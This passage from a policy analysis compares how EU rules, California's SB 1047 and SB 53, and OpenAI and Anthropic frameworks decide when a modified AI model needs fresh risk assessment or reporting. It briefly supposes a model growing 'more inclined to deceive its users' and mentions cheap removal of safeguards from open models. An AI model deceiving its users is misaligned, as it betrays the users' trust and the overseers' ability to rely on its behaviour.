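### Duties that continue through the lifecycle

Once the duties apply, they have to cover the developer's later updates in place of a new-model test. A developer must keep its technical documentation current for as long as the model is in use, and companies that sign the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* make a matching commitment. The developer must also keep applying its copyright policy. If it trains the model on additional data, it may have to revise the public summary of training content. Clifford Chance says this revision is due every six months, or sooner if the summary needs a significant update.

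For models with systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way, and the Commission has warned that it may receive more requests for information, including about changes to its models throughout their lifecycle.

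Signatories assess a model at two levels. They run lighter tests, which can be automated, at points they choose and justify in advance. These points may depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, the tools the model can use, or inference compute (the computation it uses to answer). In a full assessment, signatories identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, signatories add safeguards and start again. They must do a full assessment before first placing the model on the market and whenever the model report needs an update, though they needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

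### When a model report needs an update

The model report is the document in which a company explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code, the company must update it on having reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions that the company listed in the report as reasons the justification would no longer hold has come about.
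2. The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (such as its access to tools) have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
3. The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
4. Serious incidents or near misses have occurred that involved the model or a similar one.
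5. Developments have materially undermined the external validity of past evaluations (how well they predict behaviour outside the test), have materially improved the best evaluation methods, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

Further training therefore matters for its effects, however much compute it uses. This avoids the weakness that DeepSeek-R1 exposed in the one-third test. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports similar cases, in which institutions quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open models by fine-tuning them on fairly small data sets. A developer that did the same to its own model would have to check whether its justification still held. It would also have to check this after giving an unchanged model new tools,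 which uses no training compute.

The company ordinarily has a reasonable time to update its report. But if the reason for the update is a deliberate change that the company puts on the market, it must finish both the updated report and the full assessment underlying it before release. This resembles California's duty to publish a new report on a substantially modified version, although the EU report goes to the regulator.

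The European Commission's AI Office does not have to approve the update, and might not see it before the public gets the new version. The company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days, provided it sends an interim report without delay. A company could approve an update on a Monday, release it on Tuesday and deliver the report the following Monday.

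If a model is among a company's most capable on the market, the company must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last one, if it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Each report must also describe in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. The AI Office may learn from this that a large update is coming, but probably not exactly how large it will be.

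### Lighter treatment of similar models

A company that wants to call a model similarly safe or safer must have a safe reference model to compare it with. Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code, the reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment, in which case the AI Office must have received the report. The company must also know enough about the reference model, which the Code presumes if the model is the company's own, and have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

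The comparison has three parts. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the company must not know of any difference between the models, or anything else, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

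If the new model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, it is exempt from the six-month updates. The company also doesn't need independent outside evaluators, as the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes. The company doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of the model report. It must still write the report and justify its use of the comparison.

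These rules bring back a distinction between versions that the guidelines avoid. The Code's glossary usually defines a model as all the versions that together create its systemic risk, but when models are compared, it uses the word for a single version. A developer can therefore compare a March version with a January version, even though both count as one model under the lifecycle rule. Unlike the lifecycle rule, a judgement about whether a model has become more dangerous requires a baseline.

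The baseline can also move, because a version that has passed a full assessment can serve as the reference for the next one. Suppose each of five updates scores two points above the version before it on some benchmark, and the company reasonably considers each gain too small to matter. The last version scores ten points above the original reference, but no single comparison showed a gain of more than two. A careful assessment should reveal the cumulative gain, because each new reference needs a full assessment of its own. But the company may reuse parts of the old assessment, and it decides which parts are still appropriate.

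### How much training now follows pre-training

The European Commission describes the pre-training run as a foundation for later specialisation, which suggests one very large run followed by some smaller adjustments. That was a fair description of most language models until about 2024, but reinforcement learning has since become much larger.

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. This is hard to convert into FLOP, because "scale" could refer to the number of chips, the time they ran or the operations they performed. If xAI meant operations, the reinforcement learning used about three times as much compute as an outsider could use without exceeding the one-third threshold, but it would count as a later stage of the same model because xAI was updating its own model.

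Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train AI models, argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. It said this was because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. This is an outside estimate, and neither case is evidence of what developers typically do. But GPT-5 was generally the stronger model, which suggests that the size of the pre-training run had become a poor guide to how much a new model improved on the last.

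A developer can now change a model greatly without creating a new one. If it pre-trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and over the next two years adds four rounds of reinforcement learning, each using another 10²⁶ FLOP, the result still counts as the original model, even though 80% of the total 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was used after pre-training. A new model also doesn't have to differ much from the old one. If the same developer pre-trains a small model from scratch with 10²⁴ FLOP, that counts as a new general-purpose model even if it can do nothing that the old one couldn't.

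It can also be unclear whether a second pre-training run has taken place. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and a year later trains the same weights on another 15 trillion to improve its general abilities. The second round may be further development of the old model or a new foundational run that starts from useful weights. In the April draft, the European Commission stated that "another large pre-training run" by the same company would produce a distinct model. The final guidelines only imply this, and their definition of such a run doesn't specify whether it must start from random weights. A developer that prefers one classification could probably arrange its training to get it.

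A developer may also keep a model off the market and train it further into a later product. All of that work belongs to one lifecycle. Under the Code, the developer should assess risks throughout, but need not do the full assessment until the product is about to go on the market.

### Does the rule work?

The best argument for the lifecycle rule is that a developer's duties don't depend on how it labels or divides its updates. Under a new-model test, a developer could avoid a fresh assessment by calling a major advance version 4.1, or by splitting a large update into several that each stayed below the threshold. Neither would work under the lifecycle rule, because the duties continue throughout and compute is counted across the whole lifecycle. Continuous duties also cover risks unrelated to a release, such as those revealed by an incident with a similar model or by a better test that exposes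 an old mistake. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can also correct it without asking whether the correction creates a new model.

Critics can reply that the rule has no fixed point at which anyone examines a large update as a single step. A new pre-training run clearly calls for a full assessment, but a reinforcement-learning run of the same size leads to one only if the developer concludes that the justification it wrote earlier may no longer hold. A developer that allows generous room for improvement in its first report can make quite large updates before it has to conclude that anything has changed. The six-month report limits how long this can go on, but it covers everything since the last report without separating one big advance from many small ones.

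The rule seems better for managing risk than the compute test in the April draft, which would have required separate assessments for many unimportant updates and missed some dangerous ones. Its weakness is that it leaves so much to the developer's judgement. The Commission could reduce this discretion without changing the definition of a model, for example by requiring a full assessment whenever post-training since the last full assessment exceeded a set share of total compute. The Code already lists training compute among the possible trigger points for lighter tests, but each company chooses its own trigger points.

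## California's SB 1047 and its covered model derivatives

The European rules apply a compute test to outside modifiers but not to original developers. California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have applied one test to both. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no court or agency had to interpret its definitions. The definitions are still useful because the legislature redrew the line between a modified copy and a new model several times in under seven months, and one of its committees publicly explained what was wrong with it.

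The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, developers had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure they could shut it down. Before release, they had to test the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, they also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

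### Two routes to a covered model

These duties applied to "covered models". Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model could become one in two ways:

1. A developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cost of more than $100 million.
2. Someone fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million.

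Both costs were based on the developer's reasonable assessment of the average market price of cloud compute when training started, so a company that owned its chips could not use its lower internal costs to stay under the thresholds. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute figures and reviewed them every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

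The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". That definition was broad enough to include continued training on trillions of tokens. It probably also included reinforcement learning, which the bill didn't mention, since the model's attempts and their scores are new data. The bill didn't specify when a model counted as trained, so a developer could have argued that any reinforcement learning before the first release was part of the original training.

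### Four kinds of derivative

A "covered model derivative" was a copy or modified version of a covered model that did not count as a new one. The final text listed four kinds:

1. an unmodified copy;
2. a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning;
3. a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million;
4. a copy combined with other software.

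The bill counted exact copies of a covered model as derivatives because open models spread as copies, and the term had to include the versions on other people's computers. The second kind of derivative included a copy with access to new tools or data, or one whose safeguards somebody had removed without retraining it. The fourth kind, a copy combined with other software, could cover almost any commercial product, since companies rarely sell a model's weights alone. None of these three kinds had a limit on compute or cost, so a company could build an elaborate software system around a covered model, and greatly increase what the model could do, without creating a new covered model.

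### What changed at the line

An outsider whose changes produced only a derivative had no duties as a developer. The original developer had to plan for the derivative instead. Its protocol had to include tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and explain how those tests dealt with later modifications. The developer also had to take reasonable care that its safeguards would prevent derivatives from causing critical harm.

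An outsider that passed both fine-tuning thresholds became the developer of a new covered model. It took on all of a developer's duties, the first of which applied before it began fine-tuning. The bill didn't limit these duties to the modification, as EU law does for most outside modifiers. The same thresholds therefore determined whether the model was new, who was responsible for it and whether it had to be reassessed. The original developer still had some responsibility related to the new model, because its protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

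The definition of "developer" did not exempt the original developer from the fine-tuning test. The developer in the earlier example pre-trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP (or slightly more, so that the bill applies) and later adds four rounds of reinforcement learning of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Under the EU guidelines, it has one model throughout. Under SB 1047, if each round cost more than $10 million and counted as fine-tuning, it would have had five covered models and would have needed a protocol in place before each round. Smaller updates required much less of the developer. It did not have to send the Attorney General a new compliance statement for a derivative if it had already sent one for the covered model, though it had to re-evaluate its tests and safeguards every year.

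### Runs that fit neither definition

The $10 million condition appears in the definition of a fine-tuned covered model and again in the definition of a fine-tuned derivative. Read literally, this leaves out every fine-tuning run that costs $10 million or less:

| Compute used for fine-tuning | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | New covered model | Neither |
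| Less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered model derivative | Neither |

A run that passed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold therefore fell into neither category. Cheap fine-tuning also fell into neither, which is a much larger gap in practice because most people who fine-tune an open model spend far less than $10 million.

This was almost certainly a drafting mistake. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the fine-tuned derivatives in the July version as copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and mentioned no cost condition. In that version, every fine-tuned copy was either a derivative or a new covered model. The drafters added the $10 million condition in August, and seem to have put the same words into both definitions. The derivative clause should have covered copies below *either* threshold. The result confused lawyers, and the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech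 said fine-tuned derivatives had to use at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the reverse of the final wording.

The bill's definitions contain a similar slip. An unmodified copy of a covered model is technically a derivative, so an outsider who downloads a covered model and fine-tunes it is fine-tuning a derivative. The definition of "developer" includes people who fine-tune derivatives, but the definition of "covered model" mentions only fine-tuning a covered model. A court would probably have read the two definitions together, because otherwise the fine-tuning route would hardly ever have applied to outsiders.

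The larger gap would have mattered less than the table suggests. A cheaply fine-tuned copy would have become a derivative again as soon as someone combined it with other software. The original developer's protocol would also have had to cover the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning of any size. And if a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning could turn a covered model into one that could design weapons, the Attorney General could have argued that the covered model itself had materially enabled the harm. But unless a court corrected the text, the duty to prevent harm from derivatives would not have applied to the cheap fine-tunes that worried people most.

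### How the line developed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, set no compute threshold for deciding when a modified model counted as new. Most of its duties applied to a "nonderivative covered model". It defined a derivative as any modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software, and excepted only an "entirely independently trained" model. The California Legislature's draft of 16 April 2024 kept this definition.

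An outsider could have trained a downloaded model for longer than its original developer had, and the result would still have been a derivative. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that the original model had a "hazardous capability" even if the capability would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned it. Before release, the original developer had to implement safeguards against dangerous derivatives and place reasonable requirements on the people who made them.

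Under the California Legislature's draft of 5 June 2024, a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. The blogger thezvi discussed this change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, under the heading "The Big Fix". He wanted the text to make clear that fine-tuning included further training in the style of pre-training, so that nobody could avoid the threshold by calling a large training run something other than fine-tuning.

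Amendments replaced the percentage after about two weeks with a fixed figure of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, sets them out. The amendments also reworded the duties to cover "covered models and covered model derivatives", to close a loophole. Most duties had applied only to models that were not derivatives, and an exact copy counted as a derivative even if the original developer had made it. A developer could therefore have copied its own model to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt.

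The committee didn't explain why it preferred a fixed figure, and it had serious doubts about the new one. The original developer would have to answer for the model's safety until somebody else had added 30 per cent of the original compute. "It is not clear that this is possible", the committee wrote. According to leaked specifications, which the committee thought roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 30 per cent of which is 3.9 trillion. That is nearly 20 million times the 200,000 or so tokens, or 50 to 100 examples, after which OpenAI told customers that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour.

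This comparison is a little unfair, because a model that picks up a new tone of voice from 100 examples has not necessarily become dangerous. But the committee was right that a change can matter long before it reaches the threshold. It addressed this by letting a state agency adjust the compute figures from 2027, as evidence accumulated about how much fine-tuning could make a safe model unsafe.

The August amendments restricted the agency's power to lower the compute threshold. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, describes the $10 million condition as a permanent protection for people who fine-tune open models, which no agency could remove. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. If 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million, the lowest threshold the agency could have set in effect was 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $10 million. It could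 have lowered the figure to 10²⁴ FLOP, but a run of that size would cost $1 million and create no new covered model. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two more amended versions, dated 19 and 22 August, before the final one.

### A fixed amount or a share of the original

At 10²⁶ FLOP, the smallest amount of training the bill could cover, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 30% of the original compute, close to the one-third test that the European Commission adopted a year later. For larger models the two approaches quickly diverge:

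| Original training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁵ as a share of it | Threshold under the 25% test (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 30% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 25% | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 6% | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁷ | 3% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

SB 1047's fine-tuning test applied only to models that were already covered, so its fixed threshold did not risk missing drastic changes to small models. The threshold was at most 30% of the original model's training compute and a smaller share for larger models, so their original developers would have stopped being responsible for other people's changes after proportionally less fine-tuning. Under a percentage threshold, the amount of fine-tuning for which the original developer remained responsible would have grown with the model. At 30%, for example, the original developer of a 10²⁷ FLOP model would have remained responsible for a modification of 2 × 10²⁶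 FLOP, which is twice the compute needed to train a covered model from scratch.

The fixed figure is also easier to apply. A developer modifying someone else's model needs to know how much compute it used for the modification and whether the original model was covered, but not how much compute the original took. The bill therefore did not need a fallback threshold like the EU's. Developers of covered models had to publish their safety protocols, so others could usually have found out whether a model was covered.

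The main disadvantage of a fixed figure is that it goes out of date. As compute gets cheaper and fine-tuning runs grow, more and more routine work passes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cost condition would have counteracted this. If *p* is the price of 10²⁶ FLOP in millions of dollars, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs 0.3*p*, and this falls to $10 million when

*p* = 10 / 0.3 ≈ 33

If 10²⁶ FLOP costs more than about $33 million, the compute threshold determines whether a fine-tuning run creates a new covered model. Below that price, the $10 million cost condition determines it. A fine-tuner would need more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if 10²⁶ FLOP cost $20 million, and more than 10²⁶ FLOP if it cost $10 million. At the chip performance that the European Commission assumes in its example, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, so the $33 million price corresponds to roughly 59 cents per chip-hour. Inflation adjustments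 would have raised these prices slightly.

The crossover would also have made the drafting gap worse. A copy counted as a fine-tuned derivative only if the run cost more than $10 million but used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, runs between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP qualify. At $50 million, the range shrinks to between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $33 million, no run qualifies, because any run that costs more than $10 million exceeds the compute limit. The category of fine-tuned derivatives would have become empty unless the agency had raised the compute figure in time.

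If 10^26 operations had cost less than $33 million, cost alone would have determined whether a new or fine-tuned model was covered. A new model would have needed more than $100 million of compute and a fine-tuned one more than $10 million, so the fine-tuning threshold would have been a tenth of the threshold for a new model. This would have made the fine-tuning test relative to the cheapest new covered model, rather than to the model being modified.

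The August amendments also addressed whether to add together modifications made by different parties. Calvin explains that a person or company would have had obligations only if their own fine-tuning passed the whole threshold. This protected people who download an open model without knowing how much fine-tuning others have already done. If three unrelated companies each added 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in turn, none of them would have become a developer, although together they had used twice the threshold. Calvin expected common-law principles to stop companies from coordinating their runs to evade the rule. That seems plausible for an obvious scheme, but coordination would have been hard to prove against companies that built on each other's public releases.

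### Who answers for other people's changes

Companies that publish their weights were the bill's most persistent critics on this point, because they can't control what happens to the copies. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open models, wrote in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than a million times and uploaded over 600 derivative models to the sharing site Hugging Face. By August, Meta was claiming 20 million downloads, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

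Some critics objected that the bill expected developers to foresee what others would do with their models. SIIA (2024), a software trade association writing for an industry coalition, objected that an early version of the bill judged a model by abilities that might appear only after third-party experts had fine-tuned it to bring them out. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, not with a developer who could neither foresee nor block every misuse. Mozilla (2024), in a joint letter with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, was milder. They supported the goal of responsible development and called safety a shared responsibility, but wanted the law to allocate that responsibility in a tailored and proportionate way.

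Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that opponents feared companies like Meta would stop publishing weights to reduce their liability, which would leave startups with nothing to build on. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, said the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made nearly the opposite criticism. It argued that the June version favored models built on existing ones, which would discourage companies from training independent models and so entrench the largest developers. This argument has some force, because a startup could have left the safety duties to a large company by building on that company's model, but would have had to take them on itself if it trained its own covered model.

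Wiener replied, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, that developers would not be liable if someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model, and that they would need to be able to shut down only the copies in their own possession. He promised amendments to clarify both points. After the bill passed, he repeated in MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) that developers would not be responsible if someone turned an open model into what was effectively a different one.

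This answered only a small part of the objection. Hardly any of the 600 derivatives of Llama 3 can have come close to the two fine-tuning thresholds. Llama 3 itself was too small for the bill to cover, but its derivatives show what people usually do with an open model. The open-model companies were mainly worried about cheap changes, such as removing a model's refusals. The bill left the original developer responsible for those changes, or left them in the gap between the two thresholds.

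Other amendments helped these companies more. One required developers to take only "reasonable care," whereas earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Another limited financial penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. A third excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's model. If the attacker could have used another model just as easily, the original developer would probably not have been liable, however little the attacker had spent on fine-tuning.

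These changes greatly weakened the objection about unforeseeable misuse. A developer would have had to take reasonable care about modifications that could lead to disaster, not predict everything its users might do. By then, it was plainly foreseeable that someone could cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

But the bill still prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm. A developer can reduce that risk for a closed model by monitoring users and refusing suspicious requests. Others can remove most safeguards from an open model, so keeping the weights private might be the only way to comply. Opponents feared that the most capable open models would disappear, and the bill could have had this effect, at least for models that made mass-casualty attacks substantially easier. Supporters thought that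 such models should not be open. Changing the fine-tuning threshold could not have settled this disagreement, because it was about whether to publish the original weights.

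## California's SB 53 and the developer's own test of substantial modification

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and mainly requires developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

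SB 53 addresses modification in two places but, unlike SB 1047, sets no fixed thresholds for fine-tuning. According to the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the compute that determines whether a model is a "frontier model" includes both the original training and later changes. A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Applying the compute rule is mostly arithmetic, but the Act leaves it largely to the developer to judge whether a modification is substantial.

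### Adding up the compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. Neither run reaches the threshold, but

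8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶

so the result is a frontier model. It passed the threshold two-thirds of the way through the reinforcement learning. If the developer had already released the base model, SB 1047 would have missed this, because its fine-tuning test applied only to models that were already covered.

The company may come under the Act before its model does. The Act defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that planned both runs from the beginning would therefore seem to qualify when it started the first.

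The Act doesn't specify which operations in reinforcement learning count toward the total. In the earlier example, generating the attempts took 200 of the 260 units of compute. If the proportions were the same here and only the compute for weight updates counted, the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would shrink to about 7 × 10²⁴. The total would then be 8.7 × 10²⁵, and the model would not be a frontier model. Counting all the compute is the more natural reading, since the Act refers to computing for reinforcement learning without excluding any part of it. But a developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer counting only the weight updates.

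Each version also has its own total. If the developer made two products from the same base model and used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train each one further, each would have a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither would be a frontier model, although the developer would have used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP altogether.

Once a model has passed the threshold, every later version built on it is also a frontier model, even if the developer added only a few minutes of training. The cumulative count works well for deciding when a series of updates brings a model under the Act. After that, it can't distinguish a major update from a minor one, so the Act also needs the idea of substantial modification.

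### When a modified version needs a report

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and contact method, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A developer can put all this in a system card, the longer document that AI companies often publish with a new model.

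A company doesn't have to publish a report on an updated model that it uses only internally, or that it gives to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. A large developer must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The Act doesn't define "substantially modified". It instead requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A frontier developer with less revenue must also report on substantially modified versions, but it doesn't need a framework, so it doesn't have to disclose its criteria.

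The Act also counts "material" modifications towards the compute total but requires a report for "substantial" ones. Courts usually assume that different words in a statute have different meanings, and "substantial" sounds like the higher standard, but the Act gives no example of a change that meets one standard and not the other. It is also unclear whether a company can substantially modify a model without retraining it, for instance by connecting it to powerful new tools. The Act's definition of an AI model refers to a system that infers outputs from inputs and isn't limited to the weights, so it is at least arguable that a company can.

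The legislature could have borrowed a definition of "substantial modification" from an earlier California law. According to CalMatters' digest of SB 53, that law requires developers to publish documentation about training data when they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification to one. It defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A court might look to this definition for guidance, but it could be too broad for a report about catastrophic risk, because the earlier law requires only a description of the data.

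Leaving the criteria to developers has some advantages. They know their own models best, and the tests they use become outdated quickly. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, praised it for preserving flexibility in how developers implement safety measures. The Act also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and provides for civil penalties, so a clear criterion binds the company that wrote it. The company can change the criterion, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

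A vague criterion is hard to violate. The Act requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" the question, and a company could respond with a sentence about weighing all relevant factors. The Attorney General might still reasonably argue that an update was substantial in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever the framework said, because the duty to report doesn't expressly depend on the developer's criteria. The company could also reasonably reply that the Act required it to decide how to make that determination and that it had done so.

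The developer in the earlier example pre-trains a model with just over 10²⁶ FLOP, then adds four rounds of reinforcement learning that each use as much compute as the pre-training. It would have one model under the EU guidelines and five under SB 1047. Under SB 53, it has a frontier model from the start and must publish between one and five reports, depending on how many of the four updates are substantial. It would be strange to call a doubling of the compute insubstantial, but the Act sets no numerical threshold that rules this out.

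By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can apply it before they start training, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A developer's own test of substantial modification may fail all three criteria, but it isn't among the definitions the department must review.

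### The criteria that companies give

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It treats the EU's model report and California's transparency report as the same document and includes a section on when the company will update it. But that section never uses California's phrase "substantially modified", and its main criterion applies to models "that are subject to the EU AI Act".

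Under that criterion, OpenAI will update a report after a new risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the model's risks. OpenAI gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. It will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Separately, it may run lighter tests at certain points, which may include the release of an updated model.

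These criteria follow the EU's Code but are narrower in places. OpenAI's example about uses and integrations covers only changes that materially increase risk, while the Code's covers any material change. OpenAI's exception to the six-month update requires only that the model's capabilities haven't *materially* changed, and doesn't mention propensities or affordances. So if a model became more inclined to deceive its users but no more capable, OpenAI could skip the routine update. It would probably have to update the report anyway, because such a change should undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

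The European criterion is whether an earlier justification still holds, while California's is whether the model has changed. OpenAI's framework doesn't make clear whether an update that made a model far better at translation, without affecting any catastrophic risk, would require a new report in California. OpenAI can argue that one set of criteria is enough for both laws, since it sells much the same models in California and Europe. That may work well in practice, because a model that has become materially more capable through post-training is a good candidate for a substantially modified version.

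Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it dates to December 2025, for SB 53, and keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. The announcement of the compliance framework describes its capability tiers, its security measures, and its treatment of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but doesn't mention a criterion for substantial modification. In the same announcement, Anthropic repeats its proposal for a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified", which would bring California's undefined phrase into federal law.

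Before SB 53, Anthropic (2025) promised in its August 2025 transparency hub to publish a model card, system card or addendum "with each new model family release". This is easy to check, but the company decides what counts as a family. It could release a much better model within an existing family without falling under the promise, or start a new family with a model that had barely changed. The promise was only a minimum, and the company could publish more.

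### Anthropic's fourfold and six-month triggers

Anthropic once had a much more definite test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in late 2024 and 2025, required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was notably more capable than the last one assessed that way. A model met this test if "effective compute" had increased fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements in getting the most out of a model had accumulated. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms and data, so a developer that learns to train twice as efficiently doubles its effective compute without using more chips. The six months were calendar time because the company had no good way to measure how much fine-tuning contributed.

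This test resembles a per-generation limit more than anything in SB 53 does, since it combines a baseline, a measured gain and a period of time. But it required an assessment rather than a delay, so Anthropic could release a model with five times the effective compute of its predecessor just a week later if the assessment found the risks acceptable. Meeting either of the two conditions was also enough to require an assessment, whereas a per-generation limit requires developers to respect both its cap and its interval.

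The six-month condition probably did most of the work. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes

log 4 / log *g* years

to grow fourfold. At tenfold annual growth, this is about 0.6 years, or a little over seven months. The fourfold condition comes first only if growth exceeds sixteenfold a year, apart from sudden jumps when the company trains a much larger model. In the example of four rounds of reinforcement learning, the total compute is four times the original after the third round. If the rounds took place every six months, the calendar would already have called for an assessment each time.

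On its own, the fourfold condition would have been very lenient. To quadruple a model's compute, a developer has to add three times the original amount, nine times what an outsider needs to add to reach the EU's one-third threshold. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed in practice, but a method like DeepSeek's could still transform a model long before its effective compute had risen fourfold, at least if the estimate of effective compute didn't capture the gain. The six-month condition limited how long such an update could go without a full assessment, though it didn't measure whether the update mattered.

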